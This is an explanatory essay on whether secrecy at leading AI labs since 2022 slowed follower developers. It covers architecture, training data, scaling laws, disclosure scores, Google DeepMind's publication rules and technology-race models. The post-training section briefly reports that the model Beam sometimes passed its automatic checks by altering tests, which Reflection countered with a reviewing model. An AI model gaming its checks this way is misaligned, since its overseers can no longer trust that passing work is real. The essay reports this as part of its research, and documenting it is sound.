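# Did Secrecy at Leading AI Labs Slow Their Followers? Reduced Publication Since 2022 and Its Effects

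## Background: what goes into a language model and which parts can be kept secret

A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is in a given text, and writes by choosing one word after another. Its developers build a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and set those numbers by training the network on trillions of words. Until about 2022, the organizations with the most capable models usually published research papers explaining how they had built them. Since then, they have mostly issued technical reports, which accompany a model's release and may include little about how it was built. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for instance, did not disclose the model's size or training data.

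Reduced publication may or may not have slowed anyone down. A leading lab, or leader, is a developer whose best model is at or near the highest capability of its time. A follower is a developer trying to match what a leader has already shown. Followers include Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. How much a missing paper hinders them depends on which parts of the work they could guess, copy or rediscover, which varies considerably between stages of model building. Some developers still publish their methods. For example, the American startup Reflection AI described each stage of building its open-weight model Beam in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

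### Architecture

The architecture is the layout of the network. Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which the representation of each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the tokens before it. Beam has 52 layers and represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, a length called the hidden dimension. It is also a mixture of experts. 49 of its layers each contain 256 sub-networks, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Beam therefore uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token, so it takes much less computation to run than its full size suggests.

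A lab can withhold all of this, though not perfectly. Customers use a closed model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the words chosen. In 2024, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* showed that these probabilities reveal the hidden dimension, and applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Providers have since restricted what their APIs return. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what can still be inferred, using 32 open models whose true dimensions they could check. Their estimates were off by an average of 23% for the hidden dimension and, for models above three billion parameters, about 53% for the depth and the total size. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens of queries for models that large.

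Other ways of estimating a model's size are cheaper but rougher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size from the number of obscure facts a model knows, since facts that cannot be deduced have to take up room in the parameters. The 90% range extends from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. The usual alternative, working backward from a model's price and speed, is uncertain by a factor of two or more. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives lower bounds on size from how well models recite well-known texts.

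The exact shape may not be a valuable secret anyway. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while holding the parameter count fixed, and performance barely changed. Their models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and had no experts. At Beam's size, the greater difficulty was keeping training stable. Reflection took most of its expert design from DeepSeek's published work, including the method of spreading tokens evenly over the experts. But it judged that routing could still become unstable late in a large run, so it changed the schedule on which the balancing adjusts, which customers could not have discovered by querying the finished model.

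### Training data

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages, some from the public archive Common Crawl and some from commercial providers. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. After filtering these, removing more duplicates, and adding code and scientific documents, Reflection had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. The model trained on some of them more than once, for a total of 23.8 trillion. English web text and computer code each made up about 35% of the final mixture, science and mathematics 24%, and web text in other languages 5%.

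Much of the skill is in the filtering. Developers commonly apply published quality rules devised for MassiveWeb, a dataset that the AI lab DeepMind described in a paper but did not release. Reflection found that these rules would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text it used, about 1.8 trillion tokens. A follower using a published method can therefore be worse off than a lab that has improved on it without publishing the changes. Reflection kept its own web-page parser proprietary, and a reader without the commercial data could not rebuild the collection.

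Outsiders can learn only the general features of a hidden dataset. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied tokenizers, the lists of word pieces that companies often make public so that customers can estimate their costs. The order of a list reflects how common each piece was in the text used to build it. From this they inferred that 39% of the text used for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text used for GPT-3.5's was code. However, a lab may train its tokenizer on a different mixture from its model, and a follower who knows the proportions still doesn't know which documents to keep. Having the weights helps somewhat more. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after a round of extra training and used the difference to pick similar documents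 from the public web. This falls far short of reconstructing trillions of tokens, but on a news-classification task the substitute data gave 80% accuracy, against 65% for randomly chosen data and 88% for the expert benchmark.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Training data may also be the most valuable thing they keep secret. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in the field, argues that better data, more than better algorithms, probably accounts for most of the recent fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability. The argument rests on indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars that labs spend on data, and its author acknowledges that it is uncertain.

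### Hyperparameters and scaling laws

Before training, developers must choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). They can't try many values at full size, because a single run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Reflection tuned its settings on a "ladder" of smaller models, from 300 million to six billion active parameters, and extrapolated to the full size. It tested every proposed change to the recipe or the data in the same way, and treated compute savings below about 5% as noise.

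A model's answers and weights don't record the learning rate used to train it, so a follower has to find that setting in a paper or by experiment. For Beam, Reflection did both. Its formula for the learning rate depends on model size, amount of data and batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments to its weights). Reflection took the exponents for data and batch size from other groups' papers and fitted only the rest of the formula in its own trials.

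Extrapolation from small models works because of scaling laws, regularities in how performance improves with scale. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N, roughly as N to the power −0.076, so that doubling the size lowers it by about 5%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss to both N and the number of training tokens D:

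L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the part of text that no model could predict, and the other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow at the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra computing into size. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which was four times as large but had been trained on far less text with the same amount of computing. Other groups have since replicated the equal-growth result, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, though according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) developers now often go far past that on purpose, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper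 to run. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

The Chinchilla paper is a good example of how publication can help other labs. It showed that existing large models had been trained on too little text, and other labs could apply this finding in their next training run without repeating the 400 experiments behind it.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into a training run. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to see how each parameter should change takes about four more. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D. For Chinchilla that gives

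6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP,

close to the 5.76 × 10²³ that Hoffmann and colleagues state for Gopher. In a mixture of experts only the active parameters count, and the same sum for Beam comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

If a lab hides a model's size or the number of training tokens, outsiders can't calculate its training compute unless they know what hardware it used. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. Multiplying these numbers by the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed Reflection says it used gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, within 10% of the estimate based on size and tokens. Most leading labs also withhold these hardware details, and Wan and colleagues list compute and data among the most opaque subjects.

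### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples of good answers. Reflection kept this phase short, using it mainly to teach formats and the syntax for calling software tools, and put most of its effort into reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as a math or programming problem, an automatic check scores the result, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Models trained this way can learn to reason at length before they answer.

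Over four weeks, on about 10,500 chips, Beam made more than 100 million such attempts. Half of them took more than 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. In some attempts, Beam passed the check by cheating, for example by altering the tests, so Reflection had a second model review the passes and kept updating that model's instructions as new ways of cheating appeared. A lab can keep the problems, the scoring, the remedies for cheating and the amount of computing secret.

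The leader does, however, sell access to the finished model's answers. A follower can collect these and train its own model on them without knowing how the leader produced them, which is called distillation. This is probably the largest gap in a leader's secrecy, although the leader can narrow it. When Reflection merged two specialized versions of Beam into one, it used the probabilities that each version gave to every word in the vocabulary, whereas outsiders get only the chosen words and at most a probability for each. A lab can also hide the reasoning that comes before an answer, so that a follower sees only the solution.

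### Running the cluster

Training runs on thousands of chips stop often because chips fail. Beam's pretraining needed 103 recoveries. The job was typically running again within ten minutes, but it took longer to return to full speed, so each restart lost about an hour in all. Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection relaunched the job with its accumulated fixes, and the share of time that went into lasting progress rose from 73% to 92%. Replacing one small routine that had been crowding out communication between chips shortened every training step by 10%.

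Outsiders can't learn lessons like these from a model's answers, and they can infer only a little from its price and speed. The lessons are also hard to pass on in writing, since much of this knowledge is in code and in the habits of the people who keep the machines running. Public software makes up for some of this. Reflection built its training system from Megatron-LM, an openly available framework, and used open-source code for several of the heaviest calculations.

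### Methods, weights and demonstrations

Lists of what a developer can disclose tend to be long. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Wan and colleagues use 34 indicators just for how a model is made, including its cost and how the staff is organized. For a follower trying to catch up, the most important distinction is between publishing methods, releasing weights and showing that something is possible.

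A follower can learn methods from a paper but still needs the chips, data and engineers to use them. With released weights, anyone who has suitable hardware can run the model, study its architecture in full or train it further without paying for pretraining, but they don't learn how to make the next model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) notes that most open-weight releases leave their data and full training recipes undisclosed or only partly documented. It describes one of the rarer fully open models, whose developers also release the data and training code.

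Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed model is enough to prove that a capability exists, but not to establish why the model has it. That proof alone can be very valuable to a competitor. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing to build a model like OpenAI's GPT-3, but seem to have held back because they didn't see how useful it would be. A company that sells access to a model shows competitors what it can do and how useful it is, however little the company publishes about its methods.

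### The counterfactual question

The effect of secrecy is the difference between what happened when the leaders withheld their methods and what would have happened if the same followers, with the same money, chips and staff, could have read the papers the leaders would once have written. If a follower matches a leader's model after ten months and would have needed seven with the papers, secrecy delayed it by three months. It would have needed the other seven anyway, for things a paper does not supply. Only the ten months can be observed, because the leaders did withhold their methods. Followers also learn from one another, as Reflection did from DeepSeek, so they have some published methods to draw on even when the leaders withhold theirs.

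Comparing the years before and after 2022 does not show whether secrecy slowed followers, because too much else changed. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, which could lengthen Chinese labs' delays for reasons unrelated to publication. Spending on data centers grew enormously, which could widen or narrow the gap depending on whose budget grew faster. New developers, some of them very able, may have closed gaps that secrecy would otherwise have left open. Secrecy also hides the figures that would help separate these causes. As the Epoch AI essay points out, outsiders often do not know a model's training compute, and labs differ in the quality of their algorithms and data, so it is hard to tell whether a leader is ahead because it knows more or because it spent more.

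The evidence is therefore indirect. Documents and publication counts show what the labs stopped disclosing, economic theory predicts how rivals should respond, and case studies trace how followers matched particular models. Measured lags, statistical comparisons between labs, experiments, and research budgets give rough estimates of the delay. Earlier episodes of secrecy in other sciences provide cases whose outcomes are already known.

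## How much less the leading labs disclose

In early 2022, anyone could compare the largest language models by reading their developers' papers. The Chinchilla paper listed the size and number of training tokens of five earlier models from several competing companies. The models ranged from 137 billion to 530 billion parameters, but none had trained on more than 300 billion tokens. This supported the paper's argument that the whole field was using too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues could see the pattern only because the other developers had published their figures.

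### What the earlier papers contained

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and a table of its training data. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, 22% from a collection of web pages called WebText2, and 16% from two collections of books. OpenAI also reported how often the model had seen each source. It went through WebText2 2.9 times but saw less than half of the Common Crawl text, because OpenAI judged WebText2 to be of higher quality. With 300 billion training tokens, a reader could work out the training compute:

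6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The paper left out some of what others would need to reproduce the model. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training text, and never explained exactly what the two book collections were.

Hoffmann and colleagues disclosed more about Chinchilla. They reported its number of layers (80), its maximum learning rate and its batch size, which they doubled from 1.5 million to 3 million tokens midway through training. They also explained what they had changed since Gopher, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters based on its errors), and reported that the new one gave better results.

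Google's PaLM paper, from April 2022, was similarly detailed about a much larger model, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. It even described how the team handled sudden jumps in the loss, which occurred about 20 times during training. Each time, the team went back roughly 100 steps and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. Engineers usually learn such things from their own expensive training runs.

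### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 with the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Only a few lines cover how OpenAI built the model. They describe a transformer pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned using human feedback. OpenAI declined to give further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

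Most of the report concerns test results, such as a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. The main technical subject that OpenAI did discuss was predicting a large model's performance from small ones. It fitted a curve to the losses of models trained in the same way as GPT-4,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute and c plays the same part as E in the Chinchilla formula. Using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted the final loss accurately. But it left out the fitted values of a, b and c, and drew the graph with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so readers could not tell how much compute that was. Competitors learned that small experiments could still guide a run of this size, which was useful to know before spending a lot of money on one. They still had to do the experiments.

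Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the secrecy was mainly due to "a competitive environment" and that safety would become a reason as models grew more capable (Kahn 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe…’*). He again gave competition as the main reason and safety as a later one in an interview with The Verge (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop, he said, and many companies wanted to do the same. Asked why OpenAI had abandoned its earlier openness, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

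These statements are good evidence that OpenAI expected its methods to help rivals, but not that it was right or that every omission had the same purpose. Some observers suspected that OpenAI hid its training data partly because it feared copyright lawsuits. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count, but Vincent got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. If OpenAI was partly avoiding legal risk, its secrecy about the data is weaker evidence that the data would help a competitor.

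OpenAI's staff also told Kahn some details that the report had left out. They said the company had spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 after pretraining, using feedback from ChatGPT users, and had trained it further on simulated conversations it had generated itself, to reduce false statements. A competitor could copy the general idea but not the data. By the summer, unconfirmed accounts that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts were circulating.

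### Later models

Google's May 2023 report on PaLM 2 also withheld the model's size and most of its architecture, though the PaLM paper had given both 13 months earlier. Google did reveal that the largest PaLM 2 was considerably smaller than the largest PaLM but took more compute to train. It also reported that its experiments supported increasing parameters and training tokens at the same rate. In December 2023, its report on the first Gemini models gave parameter counts only for the two smallest, which were meant for phones.

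In February 2024, Albergotti could point to only one large American developer, Meta, that still made its research public and released its main models' weights (*Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, 2024). When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it would publish papers on its discoveries, the executive looked at him as though he were crazy.

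Leading labs now commonly accompany a release with a system card, a document mainly about the model's risks and how the developer tested for them. A system card can disclose a lot about a model and still be of little use to someone trying to build one. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, runs to about 120 pages and includes detailed accounts of tests for deception and for help with weapons. But it describes the training data only by general source, such as public web pages, data from contractors and text that Anthropic generated itself, and gives no parameter count.

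Labs have been more open about models that are not their best. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss and described their architecture in full, including the number of layers and experts, though the weights alone would have revealed this. It didn't release the training data or fully explain how it had trained the models.

### Google's rules on papers

A thin report on a finished model matters less if the company's researchers publish the same ideas in separate papers. Google restricted those papers too, as the Washington Post reported in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023). Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had for years encouraged his staff to publish freely, and they had produced nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a meeting in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, he told them they could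 share papers only once the work had been turned into products. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Google's papers included the one that introduced the transformer in 2017.

The rules had already become stricter for people working on language models in December 2022, and one former researcher described repeated, intense reviews by senior staff. Many employees at the meeting welcomed Dean's announcement, hoping it would help Google regain its lead. Others worried competitors would publish the same discoveries first, or managers would use the reviews to bury controversial work.

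In April 2023, Google announced that it was merging Google Brain with DeepMind, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. Two years later, seven current and former research scientists there told the Financial Times that the lab had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper under the new rules. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

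If DeepMind embargoes a paper for six months, the embargo alone can delay a follower's use of the method by at most six months, and by less if the follower finds it independently or isn't yet ready to use it. Papers that never pass the review could slow followers more, but nobody outside the company knows how many there are.

Some of the withheld papers would not have helped a competitor build a better model. According to Sherwood News's *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Suppressing an unflattering comparison protects Google's reputation but probably does little to slow its followers.

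### What leading labs still publish

Anthropic told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. In a statement of its views in March 2023, it had said that it generally did not publish capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Either way, followers do not get the findings, and neither reason makes sense unless the findings would be useful to others.

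The two kinds of research sometimes overlap, since a method for making a model follow instructions more safely may also make it more useful. But Anthropic can publish a lot about safety without revealing how it trains its models. In May 2024 its interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, published a paper describing millions of patterns they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Other groups could use the same technique to look for patterns in their own models, but the paper did not give Sonnet's size.

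Large companies in general continued to publish many AI papers, but Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Albergotti that the papers had become less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. A count of papers would not detect this change.

### Counting papers

The largest recent count covers AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than a billion dollars. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his colleagues searched for publications by all 317 such companies that existed between 1998 and 2025, and posted the results on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2026. They counted a paper only if someone from the company was its first or corresponding author, which usually indicates a leading part in the work. They found 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints, 2,077 in total. China Science Daily described the study in Xu (2026),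 *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper").

More than half of the unicorns had published no qualifying papers. Together, the unicorns accounted for about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of them received over 90% of the group's citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers.

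These figures show that most well-funded AI startups contribute little to the scientific literature, but they are much less informative about whether leading labs became more secretive after 2022. The totals combine 28 years, and many of the companies were never trying to build leading language models. Google and Meta are missing because they are not private startups. The study also did not track blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. Above all, a count gives the same weight to the Chinchilla paper as to a minor application of someone else's model, so a lab could publish more papers every year while withholding the few its competitors most want to read.

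### Scoring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more relevant here because it scores what companies disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Wan and colleagues wrote the latest of its three editions.

| Edition | Companies | Average | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 48 | 40 | 36 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 35 | 41 | 46 |

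The average rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, partly because the index itself changed. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit the information, and some disclosed things they had not made public before. For the third, the researchers revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. All three leading labs in the table scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but the indicators had changed, so this is only rough evidence that the labs became more secretive. The first edition came out seven months after the GPT-4 report, too late to measure the break with earlier practice.

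The total scores are a poor guide to how much a follower could learn. OpenAI scored 48 for GPT-4 in 2023, well above average, because many indicators cover things like usage policies and model distribution. DeepSeek scored only 32 in 2025, although it publishes its training methods in far more detail than OpenAI. The low scores for training data and compute matter more to a follower than the totals.

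### Researchers leaving DeepMind

Secrecy may also hurt the lab that practices it, since many scientists took industry jobs on the understanding that they could keep publishing. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that some researchers had left Google because of the restrictions. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the movement of technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of all such hires by major AI companies across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them.

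Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter publication rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing fits, but the figures rely on public information, which may miss some staff, and they can't separate this effect from other causes. Current and former employees told Nolan about large pay offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly expected to build products.

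The places people went after leaving DeepMind are evidence against publication rules as their main reason for leaving. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither company is known for publishing how it builds its best models. Someone who left mainly because it was hard to publish would have had little reason to choose either.

Researchers take their experience with them whatever their reasons for leaving, so a lab that loses staff over its secrecy may spread some of the knowledge it meant to protect. Two DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, left in 2024 to found Reflection AI, which later published its methods for building Beam.

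## What theory predicts secrecy will do to followers

Suppose a leader releases a model with a new ability and a follower wants to match it. The follower has to work out how the leader did it. It also has to gather chips and data, write the code and train a model of its own. If it does these things one after the other, its capability lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and the follower reaching it, is

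lag = discovery time + build time.

Publication can shorten only the time followers take to discover a method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which considers labs with roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power, points out that even if these labs knew a closed model's methods on the day of its release, they would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders moved further ahead.

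### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The build time is six months, and a published paper cuts the discovery time to zero.

| Discovery time without a paper | Lag with publication | Lag with secrecy | Secrecy's share of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months | 6 months | none |
| 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | a third |
| 9 months | 6 months | 15 months | 60% |

If the follower can guess the method from the product, or was already working on it, the discovery time can be zero, and secrecy then doesn't lengthen the lag. If discovery takes nine months, secrecy more than doubles the lag. The effect also depends on the build time. If a chip shortage stretches the build to 24 months, three months of discovery make up only a ninth of the 27-month lag, and the follower would gain much more from extra chips than from a paper describing the method.

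The two stages can also overlap. Suppose a follower spends three of the six months acquiring chips and three training, and its researchers can look for the method while they wait for the chips. Three months of discovery would then add nothing to the lag, and nine months of discovery would add only six. In practice the overlap is limited, because the search takes a lot of computing.

A follower usually makes a discovery faster than the leader did, even if the leader publishes nothing, because the leader's product shows that it can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, in that other labs put more effort into a problem after one lab makes a breakthrough on it.

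Secrecy causes a growing lag if the leader finds new methods faster than a follower can work them out, and a steady lag otherwise. If the leader finds one every six months, and a follower needs nine months to work out each before starting on the next, the follower falls another three months behind with each method. A follower that needs six months or less, or has enough staff to work on several methods at once, stays the same distance behind.

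### Leaders learn from one another too

Leaders also read each other's papers, so when they all stop publishing they may have to repeat each other's work. Suppose that with open publication the leaders would have reached some level of performance in January and the followers in July. With secrecy, the leaders get there in April. The followers, who can guess the method from the product, get there in October, still six months behind.

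The lag is six months either way, so comparing lags would suggest that secrecy had no effect. But the followers arrived three months later than they would have if the leaders had published. Comparing lags can therefore miss some or all of the delay.

### Using what others publish

A follower may also be unable to use a paper. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm can exploit outside knowledge only if it already knows a good deal about the subject. Absorptive capacity is their term for the ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. A firm builds this ability largely by doing its own research. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may never catch up, because it fails to see which developments matter and learning is harder the less it already knows. Hiring experts helps only partly, since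 newcomers take time to learn how the firm works and need colleagues who can understand them.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, using research spending from 1975–77 and a survey of research managers. They could not measure absorptive capacity directly, but reasoned that if it mattered, firms should spend more on research when useful outside knowledge was plentiful but hard to apply. As predicted, research spending rose more with the relevance of basic science than with the relevance of applied science, which is easier to put to use. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms also spent more on research where rivals' findings leaked more freely, although economists had usually expected leaks to discourage research. The evidence is indirect and comes from very different industries, but AI has two of the features they thought made a firm's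 own research important: it moves quickly, and much of the knowledge is hard to write down.

In the lag calculation, publication replaces the time needed to discover a method with a shorter period of study and testing. In another invented example, a strong lab might need three months to discover a method but one month to absorb a paper about it, so secrecy delays it by two months. A less experienced lab might need twelve months to discover the method and four to absorb the paper, so secrecy delays it by eight. A company with no research staff can't use the method even if it is published, so it loses nothing. Secrecy may therefore do the most harm to developers in the middle, who can follow a paper but would struggle to discover the method themselves. Similarly, in the formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower erases a lead faster if it relies little on knowledge spreading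 from the leader.

Some of the effort spent on rediscovery is useful. A lab that has spent nine months rediscovering a method has probably learned why it works and which alternatives fail, which should help it find the next method.

### Bostrom on openness

When Bostrom analyzed openness in 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He expected more openness to spread existing techniques faster in the short run, since sharing an algorithm costs little and any number of labs can use it at once. He thought the effect would be small because so much was already public. Much less is public about the leading labs' best models today, so his reasoning implies that more openness would have a larger effect.

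Bostrom thought the longer-term effect of openness depended on whether one developer became more open or all of them did. If a single lab became more open at its own expense, he thought progress would probably speed up. If a rule or norm pushed every developer toward openness, less work would be duplicated, but the profits that pay for research could also fall. Some of the incentive would remain, because copying takes time and the originator has a head start. Bostrom could not say whether progress would be faster or slower overall in this second case. The retreat from publication since 2022 is closer to the second case, since several leaders made it at about the same time, so his analysis leaves open whether it slowed the frontier.

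Bostrom's main concern about the long run was safety. If every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mostly in computing and data, and the race would be closer. A leader that needed six more months to make an advanced system safe might then have to give up its lead to a less careful rival. Secrecy could preserve a lead long enough to allow that delay.

He also argued that closed development favors large groups, and illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, an AI system requires some number of key ideas, and each group finds them independently. Suppose a small lab has a 50% chance of finding any given idea within a year. A lab with twice as many researchers then has a 75% chance. If everyone already knows all but one of the ideas, the larger lab is 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If each lab must find five ideas by itself, the chances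 are 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% and 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%, so the larger lab is more than seven times as likely to succeed. On this reasoning, secrecy hurts small followers most when a new model depends on many separate ideas. However, the calculation leaves out everything that leaks through staff, products and other followers' papers.

### Race models

Economists and others have also built formal models of technology races. Many of these cover what competitors know about each other's progress rather than each other's methods.

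*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

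With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

- 0% if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if both teams know both

In this model, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When all teams' capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts safety if a rival is close behind. More information is therefore usually more dangerous, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity between teams is low and skimping on safety gives a large advantage.

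In the model, publishing methods would matter only by changing the gap between the teams. With public capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1 and publication narrowed the gap from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader would cut its safety level from 0.8 to 0.4, which is the effect that concerns Bostrom.

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model of two states, the chance that the first one wins is

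1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where k is each state's capability minus its safety level, e is here the mathematical constant, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and over 99% if m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, above about m = 6 in their main example. In less decisive races the danger falls, mainly because close rivals gain less by cutting corners.

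Emery-Xu and colleagues used Sputnik, the first satellite, to illustrate the effect of a public demonstration. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own program low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States changed its priorities, and it had a satellite in orbit about four months later. The case fits the model, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, not as a test.

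Several assumptions of these models do not hold for today's AI labs. Both models have a single prize, but labs release one AI system after another, and a follower can earn money without being first. Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed two competitors with fixed budgets, but there are many labs, and one that falls behind can raise more money. Both models treat competitors' capabilities as independent, but labs hire each other's staff and train on each other's outputs. Labs also choose what to reveal. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave detailed test scores but withheld the methods, and neither model can represent that combination. The models are therefore more useful for thinking about how hard labs will race than for estimating how long a follower will take to catch up.

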